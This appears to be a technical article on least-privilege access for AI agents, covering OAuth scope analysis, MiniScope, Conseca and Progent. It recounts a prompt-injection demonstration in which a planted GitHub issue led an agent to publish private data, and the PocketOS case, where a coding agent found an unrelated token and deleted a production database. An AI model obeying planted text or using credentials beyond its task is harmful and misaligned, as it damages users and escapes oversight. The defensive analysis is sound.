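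Suppose the plant buys its sensors from a supplier whose API has three operations and three scopes:

| Scope | Read vibration | Read shaft speed | Change alarm limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sensors.read` | yes | yes | no |
| `vibration.manage` | yes | no | yes |
| `plant.full` | yes | yes | yes |

The agent only needs to read vibration, and all three scopes allow that. `plant.full` isn't minimal, because it allows everything that `sensors.read` does and more. But `sensors.read` and `vibration.manage` are both minimal, since each allows something that the other doesn't. With `sensors.read`, the agent could learn the speed, which is meant to stay secret. With `vibration.manage`, it could set an alarm limit so high that a failing bearing wouldn't trigger the alarm. Both scopes allow two operations, so counting operations doesn't show which one grants less.

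These grants form an antichain, meaning that no grant's footprint contains another's. The supplier could remove this antichain by adding a scope that only allows reading vibration. In principle this always works, because if footprints A and B both cover the task, so does their overlap, and a new scope for exactly that overlap would be smaller than either. But the plant can't add the scope itself, and a supplier may not want to maintain a scope for every overlap.

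### How often there is no least grant

Xu looked for antichains in the two companies' own tables. Microsoft's file contains 22,305 links between 919 permissions and endpoints, which are the addresses of Graph's operations. Google's tables cover 23,852 methods in 517 APIs. The measurement used no language model, so anyone with the same downloads can repeat it.

The tables don't include tasks, so Xu generated some from their structure. For Google, a task was all the methods for one resource, if there were between 2 and 25. For Graph, it was a group of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses began with the same two parts. A program then listed every minimal sufficient grant for each task.

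| Source of tasks | Tasks | Share with no unique least grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, delegated permissions, work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, application permissions | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, delegated permissions, personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, methods for one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

The figure for personal accounts comes from only 24 tasks. Xu links Google's much lower rate to its finer scopes within each service. Google tasks made of two, three or five methods picked at random from one API had similar rates, between 3.4 and 4.0 percent.

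These rates describe the tables and don't measure how often a working agent faces such a choice. A generated task might include reading, editing and deleting the same kind of record, while a real agent might only read it. The Microsoft file also doesn't record when an operation needs two permissions together, so Xu treated every permission listed for an endpoint as enough by itself. If that is wrong for some endpoints, some of the grants counted as sufficient wouldn't work.

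When there are several minimal grants, some can reach far more operations than others. For delegated work permissions, the widest minimal grant in a typical antichain reached 3.6 times as many operations as the narrowest, and in 27.5 percent of antichains it reached more than ten times as many. An agent that edits messages in a Teams channel could hold a minimal grant for 6 operations or one for 265. The minimal grants for managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, range from 248 operations to 12,247.

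### Fewer writes or fewer services

BigQuery is Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets. An agent that needs to read a BigQuery project's metadata (descriptive information about the project) has two minimal options. The scope `bigquery` authorises 286 methods in 10 services, including some that change data. The scope `cloud-platform.read-only` authorises 565 methods in 27 services. Xu counted 144 methods that change something under `bigquery` and 61 under `cloud-platform.read-only`, despite its name. Xu identified writes mainly by the type of web request, with exceptions for requests that only look like writes, so some of the 61 may be harmless.

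An attacker who planted an instruction in something the agent read could alter more data if the agent held `bigquery`, but could expose data from many more services if it held `cloud-platform.read-only`. The choice between them can't be made from the tables alone, because a hospital worried about leaks might prefer `bigquery`, while a company whose published figures come straight from BigQuery might prefer `cloud-platform.read-only`.

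Microsoft rates its permissions on a scale from 1 to 4. An agent that lists and creates records of which apps may access which data could use `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints, or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11. Microsoft puts both at level 4, so the rating gives an administrator no reason to prefer the narrower one. The equal ratings may still be fair as a measure of the worst that could happen, since anyone who can create these records may be able to give an app access to other data.

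Such ties are common. In Graph's two main modes, Microsoft's scale gives the same level to 67.4 and 74.4 percent of pairs of competing minimal grants. It also gives the same level to about 61 percent of comparison pairs in which one grant plainly contains the other, so most of the ties occur because the scale has only four levels.

Xu therefore compared the grants by four measures: how many operations they allow, how many of those change something, how many services they reach, and whether they include any administrative functions. Which grant was smaller depended on the measure in 28.7 percent of the Google pairs. For Graph, the figure was 23.4 percent with delegated work permissions and 15.7 percent with application permissions. To manage app registrations, for example, an agent could hold one permission that reaches 243 endpoints, of which 153 change something, or two permissions that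 together reach 297 endpoints, of which only 20 change something.

In most of the other pairs, one grant was at least as small on every measure and smaller on at least one. An administrator with these numbers could often choose sensibly even without a unique least grant. However, the measures are mostly counts and ignore how sensitive the data is. At the plant, reading the staff roster and reading a vibration sensor would each count as one read-only operation.

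### What six models chose

Xu also tested whether language models choose well among sufficient grants. Xu gave 285 Graph tasks to six frontier models, each from a different company. For each task, Xu showed them the minimal grants and larger ones in random order and told them to choose the grant that added the least authority.

Across 1,708 decisions, the models picked a minimal grant 99.0 percent of the time. They picked the grant with the fewest operations 74.1 percent of the time, and a grant that was smallest on all four measures 66.7 percent of the time. In 22.1 percent of decisions, another option was no larger than the one they picked on any measure and smaller on at least one.

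A minimal grant can still be a poor choice. `Directory.ReadWrite.All` reaches 355 endpoints, but it remains minimal because they don't include all 11 endpoints that the alternative reaches. A test that only checks for minimality would give an agent full marks for choosing it. Other benchmarks measure a different problem, in which agents pick over-powerful tools when weaker ones would do.

In a separate experiment where every option was minimal, the models chose the grant with the fewest operations in 54.6 percent of decisions when they saw only the names, and in 79.9 percent when they also saw the number of operations. With that number, three of the models chose the narrowest grant almost every time, while the other three still often chose a broader one.

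In both experiments, the models chose from a complete list. A deployed agent usually has to write its own request, and may request too little or name a scope that doesn't exist. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant, since choosing between leaks and unwanted changes is a decision about risk.

### How MiniScope computes a grant

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes this choice by calculation. The agent first submits a plan listing its intended API calls. MiniScope works out which scopes the plan needs beyond those the user has already granted, and prompts the user to approve them. It withholds the user's real credentials from the agent and gives it a session token instead. MiniScope checks each call the agent makes against the approved scopes before attaching the credentials and forwarding the call.

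For each service, MiniScope builds a hierarchy of scopes from the provider's documentation, placing one scope below another if the second allows everything the first does and more. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods fall under more than one branch of this hierarchy, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the best combination.

MiniScope instead uses integer programming, a way of finding the whole numbers that make a total as small as possible while meeting set conditions. Each scope v has a variable x(v), which is 1 if the grant includes the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The program looks for values that

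minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v)

such that, for every call in the plan, x(v) = 1 for at least one scope v that authorises it.

If the user has already granted a scope, MiniScope fixes its variable at 1 and looks for the addition that increases the objective least. These problems are small enough to solve quickly. In tests with ten real services, MiniScope added 1 to 6 percent to the agent's running time.

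The answer depends on the cost assigned to each scope. Zhu and colleagues base this cost on the number of methods the scope authorises, though developers can substitute their own figures. If the cost equals that number, deleting a mailbox counts the same as reading a folder's name. For the BigQuery task, the program would choose `bigquery`, which authorises 286 methods, over `cloud-platform.read-only`, which authorises 565, and the user would never see that a grant with fewer writes was available. For the sensor supplier's API, `sensors.read` and `vibration.manage` both have a cost of 2, so the result would depend on how the software breaks ties.

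Adding up the number of methods in each scope also counts shared methods twice. Suppose two scopes authorise six methods each and have five in common. Together they allow seven methods, but the program counts 12. If a broader scope allows those seven and three others, the program counts only 10, so it picks the broader scope and gives the agent three more methods than necessary. That grant is not even minimal in Xu's sense. A developer could fix this by giving each method its own variable and counting it once, however many of the chosen scopes allow it. The grant would then always be minimal, although the program would still have to break ties and would still treat every method as equally dangerous.

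Ranking scopes by the number of methods they cover can also put two scopes in the wrong order. Google Calendar has one scope for reading events on public calendars and another for reading events in general. The public scope covers more methods, so MiniScope places it higher in the hierarchy, as the broader scope. If either scope would permit a task, the program would choose the general one, even if the agent only needed public events. The tables that Xu used have the same limitation, because they list methods but don't show whose data each method can reach.

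Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with language models that had to find the least grant themselves from the same documentation and plan. Proprietary models such as GPT 5 matched MiniScope's answer for 70 to 83 percent of tasks, and open-source models for 20 to 34 percent. Both kinds made more mistakes when the hierarchy was deep or the plan involved several services. But the comparison treats a sufficient grant as excessive if it has a higher penalty score than MiniScope's, so a model that chose the BigQuery option with fewer writes would lose marks.

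The researchers also applied MiniScope to nine of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services. As of December 2025, six of them requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that covered 50 methods, while the least sufficient grant covered 32. Its interface offered only read functions, but the scopes also allowed it to change and delete email. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested no more than they needed.

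MiniScope protects against prompt injection only when the injected action needs a scope the user hasn't yet approved. In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope requests a scope that allows deletion, and the user can see that something is wrong. If the user had already approved that scope, MiniScope would let the deletion through. It also can't stop an agent from sending a permitted message to the wrong person. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) rejects scopes altogether as the unit of permission because of this weakness.

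### How much access goes unused

Many grants are far from minimal. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) studied 789 open-source applications built for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small functions on demand. Their software finds the calls to Amazon's services in an application's source code, looks up the permission each call needs, and compares these permissions with the ones the developers granted.

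Nearly half of the applications (47.7 percent) had more permissions than they needed. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, but the code needed only 1,896. Wildcards account for much of this gap. A developer who writes `s3:*` grants all 106 operations on Amazon's storage service, and `*` alone grants every operation on every service. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1, which reflects ordinary practice better than the totals do.

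Developers also tended to write one set of permissions for a whole application. In one example, a task-management program had five functions that shared six database permissions, though each function needed only one, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta could find such errors before the program ran because each function's code is fixed, but an agent has no fixed code to check.

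Other studies measure which permissions people and programs use. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that 1 percent of granted cloud permissions were used. A year later, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* found that 2 percent of 51,000 permissions were used, and rated half of the 51,000 as high-risk. The data covered 209 million identities, including both people and programs, so the 51,000 probably counts different kinds of permission rather than every permission each identity held. This makes it hard to say what the 2 percent means for a typical user.

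The sample in Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* is easier to interpret. It covers 2.4 million people who had 3.6 billion permissions in workplace applications, about 1,500 each, and used 4 percent of them within 90 days. Oso sells software for managing permissions and published the study with the security company Cyera, so both have a commercial interest in the problem.

An unused permission may still be necessary. An engineer may need the right to stop a pump in an emergency but go years without using it. A 90-day study also misses jobs that come up once a year. But people leave much of their access unused because they have no interest in it or don't know they have it. An agent with the same access might search every folder it can open, or follow a planted instruction to a file the engineer has never looked at.

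Another way to look for excess permissions is to compare an app with similar apps. Longo and colleagues collected 1,069 Microsoft 365 apps, sorted them by purpose and found that 139 of them, or 13 percent, requested sets of permissions that were unusual for their group. Some of these apps requested access to the whole organisation's files or calendars for no clear reason, while others seemed to lack permissions they needed. This method can't find excess that a whole group shares, such as when every calendar app requests access to everybody's calendar.

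A permission the agent uses can also be excessive for part of the task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes access that an agent never needs from access it receives too early or keeps too long. In its tests, limiting an agent to the permissions for its task reduced the total excess. However, the agent still kept permissions after their last use for just as long as an agent that gained them on demand and never gave them up. At the plant, the agent might finish reading P-101's work orders in two minutes, but its token would still give it access to them for another 28 minutes.

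## Two incidents in which a token allowed more than the task

Permissions that a task doesn't need do no harm until something uses them. In May 2025, two researchers showed how a stranger could get an agent to use such permissions. In April 2026, a small software company's agent used them by mistake, with no attacker involved.

### Private data published through GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in public or private repositories. Its MCP server lets an agent read and change these repositories for a user. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner describe how they got an agent to publish data from private repositories.

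The researchers used a demonstration account with a public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers posted one with instructions to collect information about the owner from the owner's other repositories and publish it. The owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop app, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). The pull request included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

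By default, the app asks the user to approve each tool call, but the researchers note that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The researchers found no fault in the server's code. The agent had a valid token that let it read the private repositories and write to the public one.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) compares what such a token allows with what the task needs. An older "classic" GitHub token with the `repo` scope lets an agent use roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can write, on every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two tools, both read-only, on that repository. If the user has ten repositories, the token allows up to 400 combinations of tool and repository, and the task needs two.

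The count of 40 comes from the server's August 2026 release, so the number in May 2025 was probably different. Invariant Labs doesn't specify which type of token the demonstration used. But the agent clearly had far more access than it needed, and in July 2025 GitHub still enabled every group of tools by default.

### Why people still use broad tokens

More than two years earlier, GitHub (2022) had introduced "fine-grained" tokens, which a user can restrict to chosen repositories and particular permissions, such as reading issues. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a token with read access to only the one repository would have prevented the leak. The agent would still have read the planted issue, but it couldn't have opened the private repositories or created the pull request.

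The flyingpenguin blog post *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* therefore dismisses the reported vulnerability as a bad configuration. That describes this leak fairly, but GitHub's documentation shows why so many people end up with the same configuration.

Fine-grained tokens can't do everything that classic ones can. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a user needs a classic token to contribute to a public repository without being a member, or to work in several organisations with one token. This affects open-source contributors, who are also likely to have agents reading text from strangers. A classic token that lets them contribute to somebody else's project also covers all their own private repositories.

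Fine-grained tokens are more work, too. Each covers the repositories of only one owner, and a user can create at most 50. An organisation can require an administrator to approve each token, and until then the token can read only public data. The user has to choose from 29 kinds of repository permission, most of which have separate levels for reading and writing, whereas ticking `repo` is enough for a classic token. GitHub lets people share links that prefill the form, so a team could prepare one for each common task.

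The MCP server's own instructions also lead users towards the broad scope. GitHub (2026) advises users to grant only the permissions they need, but lists `repo` first among its "minimum scopes". Even the tool that fetches the logs of a failed build requires `repo` under this older system. A user could follow the advice and still give the agent write access to every repository.

The permissions the agent needs also change as the user gives it new work. Parkinson and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of issues, then for a fix to a failing build, which requires writing code, and then for work in another repository. The user would have to create or edit a token each time. A GitHub App, a registered program with its own identity, can get tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. These tokens are close to being limited to one task, but somebody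 has to set up the app and decide what each task needs.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Crane, describes how the company lost its database. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where the company tests changes before customers see them.

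The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage on which a database keeps its data. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request, and Railway deleted the volume holding the production database, which customers were using, in what Crane says was nine seconds.

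Crane writes that the database was deleted on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement on 23 April 2026, so the date was 24 April. News reports disagree about the date. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane thought the newer backups were deleted with the volume, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

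Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane confirming this on 27 April. In Railway's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. He says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate copies offsite in case of disasters.

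When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a list of the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation for a call whatever caused it. It is better evidence that the agent had relevant instructions, since Crane confirms that the rules match those of Cursor and his own project. One rule prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for managing versions of code, so a request to Railway isn't a git command. A person would probably have understood the rule to cover deleting a database as well, but an enforcement point that applied it literally would have allowed the request.

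### What Railway's tokens could limit

Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it allowed everything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that this token covered the whole account.

They are both partly right. As of December 2026, Railway's *Public API* documentation lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace (a team's shared area), and for one environment within a project, but it describes no way to limit a token to particular operations. A token for the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume. But PocketOS wanted to manage the domains of its live services, so even the narrowest suitable token would probably have covered production, and apparently would have allowed the deletion too.

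Railway's OAuth tokens, meant for outside applications, come closer to separating the two. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* describes viewer, member and admin levels for the workspaces or projects a user selects, but no scope just for domains. In the support thread *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, brezzy1337 asked why a token could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee replied that an OAuth token needs an admin scope to delete a service, and that personal tokens bypass this check. If the same check applies to volumes, the deletion at PocketOS would have failed with a member-level OAuth token.

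Customers had asked for finer limits before. In mariocodesforfun's thread *API token read only access*, one user wanted a read-only token for working with AI agents. In August 2026, dimau asked again in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. Another user replied that Railway still had no read-only tokens and suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, which is much the same protection that had failed at PocketOS.

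After the PocketOS incident, Railway did extend its 48-hour delay on deleting volumes to the API, and it delayed the deletion of backups as well. Volumes deleted through the dashboard had already stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the API had deleted them at once. The company knew that this difference could hurt people. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* having deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same API operation. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

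The delay works, but it can confuse whoever requests the deletion. In August 2026, the user meirelon wrote in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API returned success while the volume remained visible. The user tried five ways to delete it before learning that Railway had already queued the deletion and emailed a link to cancel it. An agent might also conclude that its request had failed and try something more drastic.

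### Credentials within reach

Nobody at PocketOS had given the agent the domain token for its job. But the agent could open the file, and an ordinary access token works for anyone who has it. Parkinson and colleagues therefore define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the surrounding systems to do, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. If it can reach n credentials, and A(Fᵢ) is the footprint of credential i, its effective authority includes at least

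E = A(F₁) ∪ A(F₂) ∪ … ∪ A(Fₙ)

Removing an operation from one credential makes no difference if another still allows it. E can also grow, because some credentials give access to others. To find its full extent, an administrator would have to list the agent's credentials, add any that those let it read or create, and repeat this until no new ones appeared. The PocketOS token covered everything its owner could do through Railway's API, including managing environment variables and resetting database passwords. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and developers often keep passwords for other services in them, so the token may also have given access to systems outside Railway.

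Coding agents are especially likely to find stray credentials, since developers keep them near the code. GitHub suggests storing the MCP server's token in a file called `.env` and excluding that file from the repository. This keeps the token from being published by accident, but an agent working in the same folder can still read it. GitHub also suggests restricting configuration files so that only their owner can open them. An agent that runs under the owner's account can still open them, just as Hardy's compiler could write to the billing file.

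The same thing could happen at the plant if the engineer runs the maintenance agent on her laptop, where an old script contains the password for the measurement database. The agent's token covers only P-101, so the gateway refuses its request for P-102. If the agent then searches the laptop for another way in, as the agent at PocketOS did, it can find the password and connect to the database directly. A narrow token leads to more refusals than a broad one, so the agent has more occasions to search for a way around them. The plant should run the agent on a separate machine or in a container (an isolated environment with its own files) and let it connect only to the gateway.

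Stating what a credential is for doesn't limit what it can do, either. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno et al., 2026) describes such a case inside Railway's own systems in October 2026. An attacker stole a build-server credential that Railway had intended only for work needed to complete builds. An internal task scheduler accepted it and treated the attacker as a trusted client, which exposed the records of other customers' builds, including some of their secrets. After further exploits, the attacker obtained stored variables from up to 1.85 percent of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway then invalidated every user session and token, which should also have disabled any that customers had forgotten in old files.

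Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, where users choose the projects and no token stays on disk. Abdelwahab writes that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. For coding agents on a user's own machine, Railway recommended in August 2026 using the command-line program instead, which saves a login session there.

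### Controls that would have worked

Several controls would have stopped one incident but not the other:

| Control | GitHub leak | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Token for one repository or environment | Prevents it | Prevents it only if the token excludes production |
| Read-only token | Prevents publication through GitHub, but not the reading of private data | Prevents it, but Railway has no such token and it couldn't manage domains |
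| Shorter list of tools | Prevents publication through the MCP server if no remaining tool can write | No effect, because the agent wrote its own request |
| Hiding text from strangers | Prevents it, but also hides genuine bug reports | No effect, because there was no planted text |
| Keeping stray credentials away from the agent | No effect, because the user had connected the token to the agent | Prevents it |
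| Delayed deletion | No effect, because nobody can recall published data | Makes the data recoverable |

GitHub added some of these controls after the demonstration. Since December 2025, users have been able to choose individual tools for the MCP server (GitHub, 2025). Previously, someone who needed only two common tools might have had to load two groups containing 27 tools in total. GitHub presents the change mainly as a way to save space in the model's input, but it also limits what an injected instruction can do. With only the two tools for reading issues, the agent in the demonstration could not have created the pull request through the server. The token would still have had all its permissions, so an agent that could run commands and find the token on disk could have used them.

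The same update introduced a "lockdown mode", which hides issues and comments in public repositories from the agent if their writers lack permission to change the code. This would have hidden the planted issue, but it could also have hidden other open issues the user had asked about, because outsiders write many of the issues on public projects. GitHub also began to remove invisible characters and hidden formatting from the text that agents receive. That wouldn't have helped, because the researchers wrote their instructions in visible text.

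Invariant Labs proposes a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits the agent to one repository per session. The enforcement point compares the owner and repository named in each call with those in earlier calls. Under this rule, the agent in the demonstration could have read the Pacman game's issues, but its first attempt to open a private repository would have failed, even with the broad token. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, so it has an interest in finding tokens insufficient. Still, the rule suits people who work in many repositories but only one at a time, because they don't have to create a token for each.

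Neither this rule nor a fine-grained token works well when a user wants to copy a bug fix from a private repository to a public one. The rule forbids the task. A token that permits it must let the agent read the private repository and write to the public one, which is enough access to leak private data. Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. A token that allows this task leaves all three in place.

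At PocketOS, restricting the agent's network connections would have prevented the deletion only by blocking Railway altogether. Every request to Railway's public API goes to the same web address, whether it reads a setting in staging or deletes a volume in production, because the operation is in the body of the request. A gateway that held the token, as MiniScope does, could tell these operations apart by reading the body. The deletion request would contain `volumeDelete` and a volume number, but no mention of production. To apply a rule such as "delete only in staging", the gateway would have to look up which environment the volume belonged to. The agent said it never checked this.

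## Rules written for each task by a language model: Conseca and Progent

Somebody could have written the rule "delete only in staging" for PocketOS, but only after learning what the agent was going to do. An agent may get dozens of different tasks in a day, and few organisations can have a security expert write rules for each one. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for role-based permissions because nobody could set a person's access separately for every job. An agent's task, however, arrives as text that software can read, so a system can work out the permissions when the user assigns it.

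In two research designs, Conseca and Progent, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that task alone. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the policy. Planted instructions have no effect on this code, but it enforces the policy even where the policy is wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a related rule checker, makes the same point.

### What Conseca's policy writer may see

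*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google design that separates trusted context, which the developer believes an attacker can't tamper with, from untrusted context, which is everything else, such as the text of an email from a stranger. The agent receives both, because it can't summarise emails without reading them. The model that writes the policy receives only the user's request, the trusted context and the tool documentation.

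In Conseca's prototype, the trusted context consists of the user's name, the date and time, the email addresses and categories in the mailbox, and the names of files and folders. Trusting more context allows a more precise policy. For example, a policy writer given the email addresses can limit the agent to one colleague instead of the whole company. But every addition gives attackers another possible way in. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction. File names carry the same risk, since a stranger who sends an attachment usually chooses its name. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark of attacks on command-line agents, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) plant some of their instructions in file names, which Conseca's policy writer would treat as trusted.

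For each tool operation, the policy writer decides whether the agent may use it at all, sets conditions on its arguments and gives a reason in plain language. Tsai and Bagdasarian show part of the policy for a user called Alice, who asks the agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. In simplified form, it is:

```text
send_email     allowed if
                 the sender contains "alice"
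                 the recipient contains "@work.com"
                 the subject contains "urgent"
delete_email   never allowed
```

The checker compares each proposed command with these conditions. If the command satisfies them, the checker passes it to the tool. Otherwise, it returns the stated reason to the agent, which can try something else. The agent gives up after ten failures.

The reasons let a person review the policy, before the task starts or in a later audit, but they don't always match the conditions. In Alice's policy, the reason for the second condition is that the recipient must be one of the users in the work email list, but the condition accepts any address that contains "@work.com", including `eve@work.com.example.net`, which belongs to a different domain. The third condition is too strict because it is case-sensitive, so the checker would refuse a reply headed "URGENT".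 Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, perhaps automated ones, to confirm that reasons and conditions agree. They also suggest a simpler rule language, with conditions such as "ends with", which would make the first mistake harder to make.

### Conseca's test on 20 office tasks

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on a Linux machine with ten fictional users, whose folders and mailboxes they filled with files, invoices and messages. They wrote 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by email or reporting crashed processes. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the agent's actions. They compared Conseca against two fixed policies and against having no policy at all, running each task five times.

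| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Refused inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Permissive: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Restrictive: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The restrictive policy was bound to score zero, because every task involved writing something. A fairer comparison would have been with a fixed policy that a competent administrator had written for this office, such as one that let the agent create files and email colleagues. The measure of completion may also be loose. The agent usually completed the task of removing duplicate files under the permissive policy, even though that policy forbade deletion, so it must either have removed the files another way or received credit for a partial result.

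The agent completed two fewer tasks on average with Conseca than without it. According to Tsai and Bagdasarian, both Conseca and the permissive policy blocked steps that a task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and their basic agent couldn't find another way to proceed.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested security with a single planted email, which asked the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to `employee@work.com`. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. With Conseca, the checker blocked the forwarding in every task except one in which the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian call these results preliminary and want tests with real users' work. One attack and 20 invented tasks show that the design can work,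 but not how often it fails.

A second sample policy, from a talk by Tsai and Bagdasarian, shows how an attack could succeed using only permitted calls. The user wants the agent to forward emails about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call. Nothing in the trusted context identifies that engineer, so the policy allows forwarding to any address containing "@work.com" if the subject contains "urgent". The policy would allow what the planted email from the test requests, because that email asks for the same kind of message to go to another address at the same company. The attacker would need access to an account there.

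The checker also judges each action on its own. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that sending one email is harmless but sending a thousand floods an inbox, and the policy has no way to count them. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that an agent under an attacker's influence could predict what the policy will allow and divide a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent. They also see a paradox in protecting one language model with another that is open to the same attacks. This criticism is less convincing, since Conseca's policy writer never reads the emails that might mislead the agent. An attacker can influence the policy writer only if the developer has trusted the wrong information.

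Google now offers Conseca in Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, as a setting that is off by default. The documentation describes a language model that generates and enforces the policies, so it isn't clear whether this version uses ordinary code for the checking, as the prototype did.

Because the policy writer is kept away from untrusted text, it can't always determine which tools the agent will need. If a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the policy writer can't read the email, so it has to either permit many actions in advance or block the work.

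### Progent's rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. A rule can also state whether to stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message after a refusal. Usually the agent receives an error message that explains the refusal and repeats the user's task, so that it can continue with the task.

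An agent that pays household bills might have these two rules:

```text
allow  send_money  when recipient in ["landlord", "power company"]
                   and amount <= 2500
forbid send_money  when recipient == "power company"
                   and 500 < amount
```

When the agent proposes a payment, Progent collects the rules for `send_money` and checks the ones that forbid calls first. A payment of 600 to the power company matches the second rule, so Progent refuses it, even though the first rule would allow it. A payment of 900 to the landlord matches only the first rule and goes through. A payment to a stranger matches neither rule, so Progent refuses it, as it does any call that no rule covers. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of default refusal in 1975.

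Forbidding rules always come first, so the order in which the model writes the rules doesn't matter, and a new permission can't cancel an existing prohibition. To lift the limit of 500, the model would have to remove or change the second rule, and Progent would detect that as an increase in access.

### How a solver compares two policies

Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P' is a narrowing if

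A(P') ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old policy already allowed everything the new one does. An update that changes nothing also counts as a narrowing. Every other update is an expansion, including one that removes a hundred permissions and adds one.

Progent can't compare the two sets by listing their members, because even a single tool with a free-text argument has an unlimited number of possible calls. It translates each policy into logic instead. For a given tool, let v stand for the arguments of a call. The policy allows the call when this formula is true:

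Φ(v) = (no forbidding rule matches v) and (at least one allowing rule matches v)

The update is a narrowing if, for every tool and every v, Φ'(v) implies Φ(v), where Φ' is the formula for the new policy. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver looks for a counterexample, a call that the new policy allows and the old one refuses.

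Suppose an update lowers the limit on payments from 2,500 to 1,000. A counterexample would have to be at most 1,000 and also greater than 2,500, which is impossible, so the update is a narrowing. If an update instead raises the limit from 1,000 to 2,500, a payment of 2,000 is a counterexample, so the update is an expansion.

Progent applies narrowings automatically, since they only take permissions away. An expansion waits for approval, because the agent may have found that it needs another tool, or an attacker may want it to have one, and both kinds of request come from the same source, the results of tool calls. Until somebody approves an expansion, the successive policies satisfy

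A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker completely controls the model that proposes the updates, because the solver's comparison depends only on the rules themselves. Progent can make this comparison because all its policies use the same small language. The OAuth extension in the pump example has no general equivalent, since each organisation defines its own fields.

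Monotonic confinement doesn't guarantee that the first policy is good or stop an attacker from removing permissions. A planted instruction could lead the model to propose a policy that allows nothing, and Progent would apply it at once, leaving the user's task unfinished.

### One policy over five steps

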